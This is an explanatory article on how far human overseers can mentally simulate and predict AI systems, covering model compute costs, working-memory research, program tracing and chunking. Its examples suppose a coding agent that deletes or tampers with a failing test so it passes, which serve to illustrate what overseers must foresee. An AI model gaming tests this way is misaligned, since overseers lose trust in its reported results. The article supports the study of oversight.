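# How well human overseers can mentally simulate an AI system's behavior

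## What it means to simulate a model in one's head

An overseer of an AI system is a person responsible for judging, approving or stopping what the system does. Overseers can do some of this work afterward, by reading a finished report or inspecting a piece of code, but sometimes they must predict what the system will do before it acts. Hospital staff about to let a system answer patients' questions must do this, as must an engineer about to give one access to a live database. How well people can make such predictions in their heads depends partly on the system and partly on human memory and reasoning, so the research includes both psychology and experiments in which people try to predict the outputs of real models.

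Most of these systems are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on its parameters. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts little by little over a huge body of text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the computation again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. Reasoning systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as writing out intermediate steps before a final answer, can take many more.

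*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Part of the model's output is then commands. Software carries them out and returns the results to the model as new text, so later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

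### Three ways of anticipating a system

Suppose an overseer gives a coding agent a program with one failing test and wants to predict what will happen. In mental simulation, the overseer works through a simplified version of the agent's process in their head, step by step. They might imagine the agent reading the error message, opening the file it names, changing a line and running the test again. In goal-based prediction, the overseer reasons from what the agent is trying to achieve. Its task is to get the test to pass, so the test will pass. The overseer can also extrapolate from the agent's record. If the agent fixed 45 of the last 50 failing tests, it will probably fix this one.

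These methods fail in different ways. An error in one step of a mental simulation carries into every later step. Goal-based prediction avoids that problem but requires the overseer to have the goal right. An agent that is in effect aiming to pass a test, rather than to write a working program, may delete the test's contents, and an overseer who assumed it was aiming for a working program will not predict this. Extrapolation requires no theory of the system, but new cases must resemble the old ones. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap" here, meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. In practice an overseer is likely to mix all three methods, and it can be hard to tell which of them produced a correct prediction.

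### Five hundred years per token

Taken literally, simulating a model would mean doing its arithmetic. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) made this a standard for judging whether a model is transparent. A model meets the standard, which Lipton called simulatability, if a person could start from the input and the parameters and work through each calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The strict sense is still in use, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026).

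For a language model the cost is easy to estimate. According to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the number of operations needed for one token is roughly

C ≈ 2N + 2LTd

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers (successive stages of the computation), T the number of tokens in the preceding text, and d the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The first term is 2N because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The second term is usually small, and the more detailed formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also approaches 2N as models grow.

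A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. This is a small model by current standards. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used one of this size, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a target for prediction experiments. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person who did one operation every second, without sleep, would need about 500 years to produce the probabilities for a single token. With 32 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 tokens of preceding text, the second term adds eight years. The person would also have to do these operations for each token of the question, so a one-word reply to a 20-token question would take about 10,000 years.

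Lipton noted that a large model can need little work for one prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of branches but need only ten comparisons for any one case. A standard language model has no such shortcut, since it uses nearly all of its parameters for every token. Some models divide their layers into blocks, or "experts", and Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, count the experts in a layer separately from those active for a given token. If such a design cut the work to a tenth, it would still take fifty years.

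Lipton did not specify what counts as a reasonable time, but thought the limits of human cognition would keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude. At one operation a second, a person with pencil and paper could compute the output of a linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) with about 1,800 weights in an hour. The 8-billion-parameter model is more than four million times larger. Without pencil and paper, the person would exceed the limits of working memory, the small store that holds information while it is in use, long before the hour was up.

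Besides the problem of speed, the parameters have no labels to show what they do. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the developers describe the billions of computations behind each word as "inscrutable to us". They had built tools to trace parts of the computation, but even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work, and the tools captured only a fraction of the computation.

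### The reduced model in the overseer's head

An overseer's mental model of an AI system must be far smaller than the system itself, perhaps a few rules of thumb about how it tends to proceed. It can predict well and still describe the process wrongly. A person adding 36 and 59 sums the units, carries the one and gets 95. Anthropic found that a Claude model gets 95 from two parallel computations, one that approximates the sum and one that determines the last digit. An overseer who assumed the model carried the one would have predicted the answer correctly but been wrong about how the model reached it.

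The same researchers made a mistake of this kind. They expected the model to write the second line of a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Instead they found candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", active inside the model before the line began. Both accounts predict a line that rhymes. The researchers told them apart by suppressing the internal representation of "rabbit", after which the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". A wrong reduced model may therefore predict ordinary cases correctly but fail once the conditions change, and the overseer can't foresee this from its past successes.

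### What there is to predict

How well a reduced model works depends on what the overseer uses it to predict. Exact wording, such as the text of the coding agent's repair, is the hardest to predict. It is easier to predict which answer or action the system will choose, for instance whether the agent will edit the program or the test. Success or failure is usually easier still, since an overseer can expect a repair to work without knowing what it will be. The rate of a behavior over many cases is the easiest to predict.

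Experimenters' scoring rules reflect these differences. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth scored each prediction both by exact match with the model's answer and by token overlap, which gives partial credit when a prediction has the right substance but misses some of the words. For a yes-or-no question, the wording and the answer are the same, so there is no difference between the top two levels.

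Rates are easier to predict than single cases because the uncertainty of single cases averages out. If an agent tampers with the test in 10% of tasks, independently each time, then in 1,000 tasks it will do so between about 80 and 120 times, with 95% probability. An overseer who knows the rate can forecast that total without knowing which tasks will be affected. The total may be enough to decide whether to use the agent at all, but it is not much help in deciding whether to approve the next task.

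### Measuring predictions

Since nobody can meet Lipton's strict standard for a large model, experimenters mostly define simulatability by behavior, as how accurately an observer can predict a model's outputs, often with the help of an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. In *ConSim* (2025), the predictor receives a description of the task, studies examples with the model's outputs, and then guesses the model's outputs for new inputs. The score is the share of correct guesses. The predictor may be a person or, as in *ConSim*, another language model. The score doesn't depend on how the predictor arrived at the guesses, so a high score doesn't prove that anyone mentally simulated the model.

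Two tasks recur in this research, both dating back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output from a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a changed one. For example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) pairs "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" with the same question about a sports car. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, the person identifies what change to the input would produce a desired output; Hase and Bansal turned it into a prediction task.

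It is less obvious what to do when the available information does not settle the changed case. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators disagreed about "Can turtles outlive sharks?" after reading an explanation that implied a comparison of lifespans but gave neither animal's. The paper's precision score covers only the changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input, which is closer to an overseer's position because an overseer cannot leave out the hard cases.

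A person's accuracy at predicting a model means little without knowing what they could score without understanding the model. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, someone who knows the subject can score 90% by always predicting the correct answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim specified that the person must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output", and Hong and Roth told participants in their cheetah experiment to predict the answer of a "robot" and set aside their own beliefs. Instructions alone do not remove the advantage, though, so Hase and Bansal balanced their data between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, which kept people from succeeding by guessing the true answer. An overseer most needs to foresee the model's mistakes, and someone who always predicts the correct answer will miss them. Similarly, in counterfactual tasks, a person can score well by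 repeating the model's original answer if most changes to the question don't affect it.

Prediction accuracy also has an upper limit. Bengio and colleagues note that systems can give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs, and random sampling is one cause. Suppose a model answers the same question yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time. An overseer who knew these probabilities exactly could be right at most 70% of the time, by always guessing yes. Running the model once to predict its next answer would do worse, since two runs would agree in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). Exact wording is much harder to predict. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, an overseer who always picked it would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching all 200 tokens of an answer. Setting the model to always choose the most likely token removes this source of error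 in principle, but deployed systems often do sample.

Under such a ceiling, the best an overseer can do is state a probability. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of predictions that prove right. For example, about 80% of the predictions that a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence come true. Calibration does not require much insight, since a person who gives the overall rate for every case can be perfectly calibrated and unable to tell one case from another. Hong and Roth asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Such ratings can show whether people are right more often when they feel surer, but not whether a rating of 4 means 80%.

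### When an overseer has to anticipate

An overseer can often wait and check the result. This works only if they can recognize an error when they see it and can still undo it.

The condition that overseers can recognize errors fails when the work is too difficult for them to check. A person who cannot tell a sound proof from a flawed one, for example, cannot catch errors by waiting to see the proof. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not check unaided. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

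When an error cannot be undone, overseers have to judge how a system will behave before it acts. Deployment can be irreversible because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the parameters for download. Testing beforehand helps, but Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that for complex tasks, no one can list all the situations in which a system may fail. Overseers therefore also have to judge how the system will behave in situations that no test covered.

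Users of AI agents face the same choice at every action. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action in advance. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

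For most actions, that may be a sensible trade. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents on Anthropic's public interface, a Claude model judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and a user who no longer approves each step has to anticipate them. Anthropic classified the actions one at a time, so the figure doesn't capture harm that builds up over a series of easily reversed steps.

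## Working memory and the limits of step-by-step simulation

To simulate a coding agent step by step, an overseer has to remember the current state while working out what happens next. They need to know which file is open, what the error was and what the agent has already changed. Psychologists have measured how much people can keep in mind and how far they can run a process forward in their heads. Most of these experiments had nothing to do with AI, so their relevance depends on how closely their tasks resemble an overseer's.

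### From seven items to four

The best-known estimate of working memory capacity comes from Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In one task Miller reviewed, a person hears a list of digits or words and repeats it in order. Most adults manage about seven items. Miller argued that the limit applies to chunks, which are groups of items that long-term memory lets a person treat as one. For example, someone who knows the company IBM can remember the letters I, B and M as one chunk instead of three separate items.

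Repeating a list is a poor measure of storage, because people can rehearse the items or group them as they listen. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, Cowan (2001) gathered experiments that made this difficult, for example by having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud. The results suggested that people can hold about four chunks. Cowan's later article, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gave a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. These estimates are compatible with people's ability to repeat about seven items from a list, since rehearsal and grouping help them do so.

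The measured limit of working memory also depends on how recall is scored and whether people can rehearse. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) reviews two studies by Chen and Cowan in which people learned pairs of words beforehand. When scoring required the exact order, people recalled four learned pairs about as well as eight single words, which suggests a limit of eight words. Under looser scoring, six pairs were no harder than six single words, which suggests a limit of six chunks, whether single words or pairs. When people could not rehearse silently, they recalled about three chunks, regardless of list length or chunk size.

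An overseer working out an agent's next action has little chance to rehearse, so three or four chunks is probably a better estimate of their working memory capacity than seven. Splitting the information between text and charts is unlikely to get around this limit. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* points out that, in Cowan's framework, the overall limit still applies when some of the material is words and some is pictures. However, the amount of information in each chunk can change, depending on the overseer's expertise.

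### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists disagree about what limits working memory. On one view, it has a small, fixed number of slots, so an overloaded overseer would lose any item that didn't get one. On the other, people divide a limited resource among everything they are trying to remember, so each added item would make the overseer's memory of the rest less precise.

Zhang and Luck (2008), in *Discrete Fixed-Resolution Representations in Visual Working Memory*, briefly showed people several colored squares and then asked them to pick out the color of one of them on a color wheel. With more than about three squares, people guessed at random more often, but their other answers did not become less precise. This supports the view that working memory has a fixed number of slots. Bays and Husain (2008), in *Dynamic Shifts of Limited Working Memory Resources in Human Vision*, found that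 precision began to fall as soon as there were two items rather than one, with no sudden change at four, which supports the view that all items share a limited resource. The two views are hard to tell apart because Zhang and Luck also saw precision fall between one item and three, which they explained by supposing that one item can occupy several slots when there are slots to spare.

A third account attributes the difficulty to interference between similar items. If interference is the main problem, three colors and three shapes should be easier to remember than six colors. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan designed their experiment to test this prediction.

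An overseer might try to keep six facts about two agents in mind, including a spending limit for each. If the slots view is right, the overseer may forget one limit altogether. If working memory is a shared resource, they may remember that there was a limit but only roughly how much it was. Interference could lead them to attach the right amount to the wrong agent, which may be the most dangerous mistake because they wouldn't notice anything missing. Under all three accounts, a person can't hold twenty exact values at once.

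### How many variables a person can relate

Predicting an AI system's behavior often depends on how several facts combine. For example, an agent might be more likely to tamper with a test when it is short of time, but only if it has permission to edit test files. The effect of time pressure then depends on permission, which statisticians call a two-way interaction. If that dependence in turn varies with how the user worded the instructions, the interaction is three-way. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, from 8 with three variables to 16 with four and 32 with five.

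In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can consider at once. They asked 30 academics and graduate students to interpret interactions shown in graphs, a kind of data all of them had experience with. They chose interactions because a person has to consider all the variables together and cannot easily split up the problem. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that people can handle a structure of about four variables at most.

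Since the graphs supplied the data, the difficulty lay mainly in relating the variables, so an overseer with a complete list of the relevant facts could have the same trouble. The limit is less strict when the problem can be split into parts. For example, if no other variable matters when an AI system lacks permission to edit test files, an overseer can settle those cases first without considering the other variables. A given system's behavior may not divide this neatly, and the overseer may not know whether it does.

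Participants' confidence fell along with their performance, so they seem to have noticed that they were struggling. In a statement from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford was more concerned that overloaded workers may simplify the task by leaving out some factors, especially under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances. Leaving out a factor makes the problem easier, so a worker who does this may feel quite confident about the answer.

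### One imagined object at a time

People can track around four moving objects on a screen, according to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, and up to eight if the objects move slowly enough, according to *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Balaban and Ullman tested how many moving objects people can track in their imagination, using nine experiments with 313 people in total. Participants watched an animation of one or two bouncing balls. The balls then vanished, and participants had to continue the motion in their heads and judge when each ball would hit the ground.

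The researchers compared the answers with two computational models: a parallel model, in which a person moves both imagined balls at once, and a serial model, in which they move only one at a time. Suppose one ball should land after two seconds and the other after three. Someone who imagines both in parallel should give answers of about two and three seconds. In the simplest serial account, a person follows the first ball to the ground before starting on the second, so the second answer is about five seconds.

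People's estimates were close to the truth with one ball, and the serial model best fit their answers with two. Strong cues that the balls belonged together, such as moving in tandem, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Much simpler physics did not remove it either. The experimenters also ruled out difficulty giving two responses as the cause, and offering participants money for correct answers made no difference. Ullman told the Harvard Gazette that he and Balaban had expected a limit of three or four objects (*Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*, 2025).

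A limit on how many moving balls people can imagine does not by itself show that they can follow only one AI agent at a time, because agents act in discrete steps and an overseer can mentally pause one without losing track of its speed. More generally, remembering things and updating them are different abilities, so people may be able to remember four things but not update all four at once. Even imagining things that stand still seems harder than remembering them. Atkin, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *The relation between the capacities of imagination and visual memory in the short-term*, found a lower capacity for imagined items than for items that people had seen and were holding in working memory.

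### Following a machine part by part

People cope with this limit by working through a system in pieces. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) describes an experiment with a diagram of a rope running over three pulleys. People took longer to tell which way the middle pulley turns than the upper one, and longer still for the lower one. When someone pulls a real rope, all three pulleys turn at the same moment, so people who pictured the whole system in motion should have answered equally quickly for each. Eye movements also showed that, to answer a question about the middle pulley, people looked at it and the parts before it in the causal chain, but not the parts after it.

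Step-by-step simulation suits an agent that takes one action after another. A group of agents that affect one another is harder to simulate, because the overseer has to advance one agent, remember its new state, advance the next, and then check whether the second agent's action changed anything for the first.

The accuracy of mechanical simulation is less likely to carry over. In another experiment that Hegarty reviews, people had to say at what angle water would pour from a thin glass and from a wide one. They did badly when they reasoned about it explicitly, but were almost always right when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty glass. They could not do this lying down with the glass turned sideways to match, which suggests that they were relying on a lifetime of handling objects under gravity. Nobody has this kind of experience with the inside of a language model. People also make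 surprising mistakes when they mentally simulate familiar objects. In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people routinely lost track of which object was which and often reversed the order of events.

People can sometimes use a rule instead of simulating each step. Hegarty reports that people asked about a row of interlocking gears at first imagined each gear turning in order. Many then noticed that neighboring gears always turn in opposite directions, and used that rule instead. The rule makes it as easy to work out which way the last gear turns in a row of 50 as in a row of five, because the answer depends only on whether the number of gears is odd or even. A reliable rule about an AI system, such as that it always stops when the tests pass, would save an overseer the same effort. But a rule about a language model is less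 safe than the gear rule, because it usually rests on past behavior rather than on how the system works.

### Experts use about three factors and six steps

The experiments described so far used unfamiliar laboratory tasks. The psychologist Gary Klein studied people such as firefighters and nurses, who make decisions under pressure in jobs they know well. In an analysis published in 1995, Klein and Beth Crandall reviewed cases in which such people had used mental simulation. According to Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998), the simulations rarely involved more than three factors and usually ran through about six transitions from one state to the next.

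One of Klein's examples is a forecast of the Polish economy for 1990, the year Poland moved to a free market. The expert, Andrzej Bloch, reduced the problem to inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Bloch correctly predicted that annual inflation would jump from 80% to about 1,000% for a few months, then fall sharply as people stopped buying. But unemployment rose more slowly than Bloch had predicted, and the exchange rate settled at around 900 zlotys to the dollar instead of about 1,400. Bloch blamed both errors on the government being less ruthless than it had promised, both in closing unproductive factories and in letting the market set prices.

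Klein presents this as an impressive simulation, and the inflation forecast was impressive. The simulation also shows the drawback of working with three factors, because it left out the government's resolve, which two of the three forecasts depended on.

The figures of three factors and six steps are less solid than the experimental ones. They describe what people did in a set of cases, mostly recounted from memory, and people may leave out steps that have become automatic. Klein plausibly attributes the limits to working memory, but experienced people may also stop at six steps because they know enough to act by then. The figures are best read as a description of normal practice. If an overseer needs ten factors and forty steps to simulate an agent, they are attempting something that Klein and Crandall rarely saw experts do.

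### Tracing a program line by line

Tracing a computer program by hand is much closer to simulating an AI system, because the person applies exact rules to changing values and has to reach a definite answer. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan ran four experiments for *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021). The participants could read Python code and agreed not to use pen and paper.

The first experiment measured storage alone. Fifteen people saw ten pairs such as "x = 4", each for two seconds, and then gave the value of each variable from memory. They got about 7 of the 10 right on average (6.5 when the variables were single letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns). Scores varied widely, and five people averaged nine or more. Seven pairs is well above Cowan's four chunks, probably because participants could rehearse and group the pairs.

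In the second experiment, people had to calculate as well as remember. They saw an 11-line program one line at a time. An early line might be "x = 3 + 4", and later lines added or subtracted variables set in earlier lines that were no longer visible. Each run ended at the first wrong answer. On average, people reached line 7.9, counting a run with no errors as line 12. The 14 participants were given ten programs each and made 101 errors, so 39 of the 140 runs (28%) had no errors.

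Crichton and colleagues estimated from the average stopping point that people could hold about six variables while calculating, not significantly fewer than in the first experiment. This estimate may be too high. Each later line used only two of the earlier variables, so a person could forget some of the others and still get the line right. Someone at line 8 who remembered only four of the seven earlier values would still know both values in 6 of the 21 possible pairs. The two-second pause between lines also gave people time to rehearse.

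Of the 101 errors, 53 could have come from swapping two variables, such as using the value of t where the program called for b. The other 48 were calculation errors, which tended to come earlier (median line 3.5) than swaps (median line 7). This fits the idea that swaps become more common as memory fills up, but part of the pattern could be chance. The researchers counted any wrong number as a swap if mixing up variables could have produced it, and more wrong numbers meet that test when there are more variables.

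In the third experiment, people could look at the whole program, but every line was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. About half the time they worked from top to bottom. Otherwise they began with the final line and looked up each value as they needed it. Working backward requires remembering less about values but more about one's place in the problem, and it was the worse strategy on these programs. People who used it revisited each line 1.37 more times on average, which the researchers took as a sign of forgetting. The difference disappeared in a fourth experiment, in which the programs consisted of functions that called one another.

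These results apply fairly directly to an overseer who reads a script that an agent has written and wants to know what it will do. Real scripts are harder to trace in some ways because they overwrite files and change variables in place, neither of which Crichton and colleagues tested. But an experienced programmer can recognize a familiar pattern, such as sorting a list, without tracing it. The results apply less directly to simulating the language model that wrote the script. Participants went wrong within a dozen lines of single-digit arithmetic even though they knew exactly what every line did, whereas somebody simulating a language model doesn't know the rules it follows.

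### Running small machine-learning models by hand

Slack and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested 1,000 people on real but very small machine-learning models: decision trees, logistic regressions (which add up weighted inputs to choose between two answers) and neural networks. One task was forward simulation in Lipton's strict sense, in which participants worked through the model's operations themselves, and the other was counterfactual simulation.

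The researchers counted the operations, such as additions, multiplications and comparisons, that a person would need to run each model. People's accuracy fell as the count rose. They were more accurate with decision trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks, but neural networks also require more operations, so it is hard to say how much the type of model and the number of operations each contributed. A person following a decision tree also has less to remember, because each comparison leads to the next and there are no partial sums to keep.

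Of these results, this one applies most directly to AI systems, because the task was to predict a machine-learning model's output by working through its operations. But the models were tiny compared with a language model, which needs billions of operations to produce a single token. The experiment shows that accuracy falls as the number of operations grows, even when that number is small. This doesn't mean people fail at predicting large models, since nobody predicts those by working through their arithmetic.

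### How errors compound

If an overseer has the same probability p of getting each step of a simulation right, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. With 95% accuracy and 20 steps, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance drops below half at the fourteenth step. To get all 20 steps right nine times out of ten, the overseer would need about 99.5% accuracy at each step.

| Accuracy at each step | 6 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
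|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 37% |

A person who is 95% accurate at each step has a good chance of getting all six steps right, and six steps is the length of a typical simulation in Klein and Crandall's cases. A small error rate matters much more when simulations are much longer.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so getting the first ten steps right doesn't change a person's chance of getting the next one right. The second program-tracing experiment allows a rough check. Its counts imply that people got about 90.5% of the lines they attempted right. If errors were independent, they should have finished about 33% of the 11-line programs without an error. They finished 28% without one, so the formula was close but slightly overestimated their success.

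Steps get harder as memory fills, so overseers who test themselves on short tasks can overestimate how well they would do on longer ones. Crichton and colleagues cite work by Hitch (1978) on mental arithmetic, in which the chance of forgetting an intermediate result rose steeply with the number of calculations done since. For example, an overseer who gets each of the first five steps right 95% of the time, and each later step right 90% of the time, has about a 16% chance of getting through 20 steps without an error. If their accuracy had stayed at 95%, the chance would be about 36%.

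The independence assumption can also fail in the overseer's favor, when errors cluster. Suppose an overseer predicts every step correctly in half of an agent's tasks and has a 90% chance of being right at each step in the other half. Average accuracy is still 95%, but the chance of a flawless 20-step simulation is now 56%. Bloch's errors clustered in this way, with one wrong assumption behind two of them. Clustering makes perfect simulations more common, but it also means that an overseer who is wrong may be wrong about many things at once.

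A simulation can give the right answer without being right at every step. If a coding agent opens the wrong file, notices, and then opens the right one, an overseer who did not foresee the detour may still correctly predict that the test will pass. On a yes-or-no question, a person who loses track can also guess. Someone who traces 36% of cases correctly and guesses at random in the rest will be right 68% of the time. The calculation therefore describes how often an overseer can follow the whole process, but they may correctly predict its result more often than that.

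People may not account for how uncertainty compounds when they judge the likelihood of a sequence of events. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that participants sometimes rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible, even when the events were simple physical ones. A detailed prediction of what an agent will do next could seem more convincing for the same reason, although each added detail is another chance to be wrong.

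### What pen, paper and software can do

Most of these limits concern what people can do unaided, but overseers can use aids. Klein notes that people get around the limits of memory by writing things down, drawing diagrams of the transitions, or treating several steps as one. Crichton and colleagues expected that many of their experiments would have had very different results if participants had been able to use a pen. A person with a written list of variables no longer has to remember which value belongs to which name, so swaps should become rare.

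Notes can also help over longer periods. Klein describes a team fighting a forest fire in Idaho that realized in a planning meeting that it had already decided the issue it was discussing some days before, but nobody could remember the decision. An observer from Klein's group found it in a notebook and read it out, and the team began to use the observer as its official memory. An overseer who supervises an agent for several days could easily have the same problem.

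Software can keep the record automatically. Crichton and colleagues suggest that programming tools should show the variables in use at each line, and mention that Lean and DrRacket display some of this information. They also point out that GitHub's page for reviewing code changes has no place for rough working notes. People who trace a program from the top down may need a list of values, while those who work back from the end may need a record of the path they took.

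Paper can store values, but it doesn't make the individual steps easier or fewer, and it can't supply a rule the overseer doesn't know. If an overseer doesn't know which of two conflicting instructions an agent will follow, writing both down won't help. In the program-tracing experiments, participants knew the rules and storage was a large part of the problem, so a pen would probably help a lot. With a language model, not knowing the rules is likely to matter more than storage.

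At some point the software runs the steps itself, either by executing the script in a protected copy of the system or by running the model on a trial input. Such a test is often the best way to find out what will happen, but it is not mental simulation, and the overseer then has to judge whether the real case will resemble the trial.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People need some sense of where their understanding ends to know when to work something out on paper or run a test, and they are often bad at judging this. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, cylinder locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote detailed, step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings. Rozenblit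 and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

People greatly overrated their knowledge of devices and natural phenomena such as tides, but they overrated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and procedures such as baking cookies only slightly or not at all. Rozenblit and Keil proposed that people can work out a good deal about a device while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they already had. Consistent with this, people overrated their understanding of a device more when a larger share of its parts was visible.

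Ullman described a similar illusion about imagination. Participants in the bouncing-ball task could not follow two balls, but a person imagining a tower of blocks falling can seem to see all of it fall without noticing any limit.

Participants in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments did not judge AI systems, so applying the illusion to overseers is an analogy, though a close one. An agent's messages and actions are visible, but the computation that produces them is hidden. By the account above, seeing the messages and actions could make an overseer feel that they understand the computation too, and a fluent explanation from the system may strengthen that feeling. Halford's participants lost confidence as the problems got harder, but they had been made to work through them. An overseer who approves an agent's plan after a quick look has not done that work and may stay confident.

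Overseers can also use Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to check their own predictions. Before relying on a prediction, an overseer can write down what the agent will do at each step and why. If they get stuck at the third step, they didn't reach the prediction by simulating the agent. It may still be right, for instance because it follows from the agent's goal, but then the overseer should judge it on those grounds.

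Writing out the steps does not help much if the overseer is attached to a wrong account of the system's behavior. Klein warns that people who have built a mental simulation tend to explain away contradicting evidence piece by piece and lose track of how much they have dismissed. As a remedy, Klein recommends the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed and ask why. An overseer could imagine that an agent has deleted a customer's data and try to work out how that happened. Klein found that the exercise seemed to make people less confident in their original plan, but this does not show that it makes their predictions more accurate.

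## Chunking and what memory training can change

An overseer whose working memory holds about four chunks could try to learn to fit more into each chunk, or train working memory itself to hold more. People have made very large gains by learning bigger chunks, but only for material they have practiced. Attempts to enlarge working memory have produced much smaller gains.

### How a chunk forms and comes back

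A chess beginner who sees a king near the corner of the board, with a rook next to it and three pawns in front, has to remember five pieces and their squares. An experienced player has seen this arrangement in hundreds of games, because it results from castling, a common defensive move. The pattern is already in their long-term memory, so they only have to remember one thing, a castled king.

Chase and Simon (1973) proposed in *Perception in Chess* that working memory then holds only a label for the pattern, while the details stay in long-term memory. The player rebuilds the position on an empty board by using the label to find the pattern and reading off its contents. They cite an estimate from work on mental arithmetic that starting on a chunk takes about two seconds and retrieving each further element takes 0.3 seconds. At that rate, the castled king would take a little over three seconds.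 A player with four such labels in working memory could put 20 pieces back on the board.

The label brings back only what the stored pattern contains. If one pawn has moved forward a square, the player needs either a separate pattern for that variant or room in working memory for the exception.

### Masters and novices at the chessboard

Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real games.

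The master therefore had bigger chunks, not a better memory in general. The first chunk the master recalled averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of the same color.

The master also recalled more chunks per position than the beginner, about eight compared with five, which Chase and Simon had not expected. They suspected that the master was either organizing the chunks into larger groups or working out where pieces ought to be. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose earlier experiments they were repeating, had pointed out that people could get more than 44% of a position right just by setting up a typical one. An overseer's memory of what an agent did might also be partly guesswork, in which case it would be least accurate when the agent had done something unusual.

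De Groot had also found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but the masters chose better moves to analyze. If overseers are similar, experience will do more to help them choose which possibilities to consider than to increase the number of steps they can follow.

In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces from random boards than the weakest did in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which is weak evidence because it tested only three players on a handful of boards. The stronger players' advantage was small. A gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, corresponded to recalling about one more piece on a random board and about five more on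 a real one. Gobet and Simon think that random boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and that masters spot more of them because they know more patterns.

They also proposed template theory, which *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) describes alongside its main rival. A template is a large pattern with perhaps a dozen fixed pieces and some slots for details that vary. Each slot can hold a piece, a square or a smaller chunk, so one template covers many positions. For example, a player doesn't need a separate pattern for a castled king with an advanced pawn.

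### From seven digits to eighty

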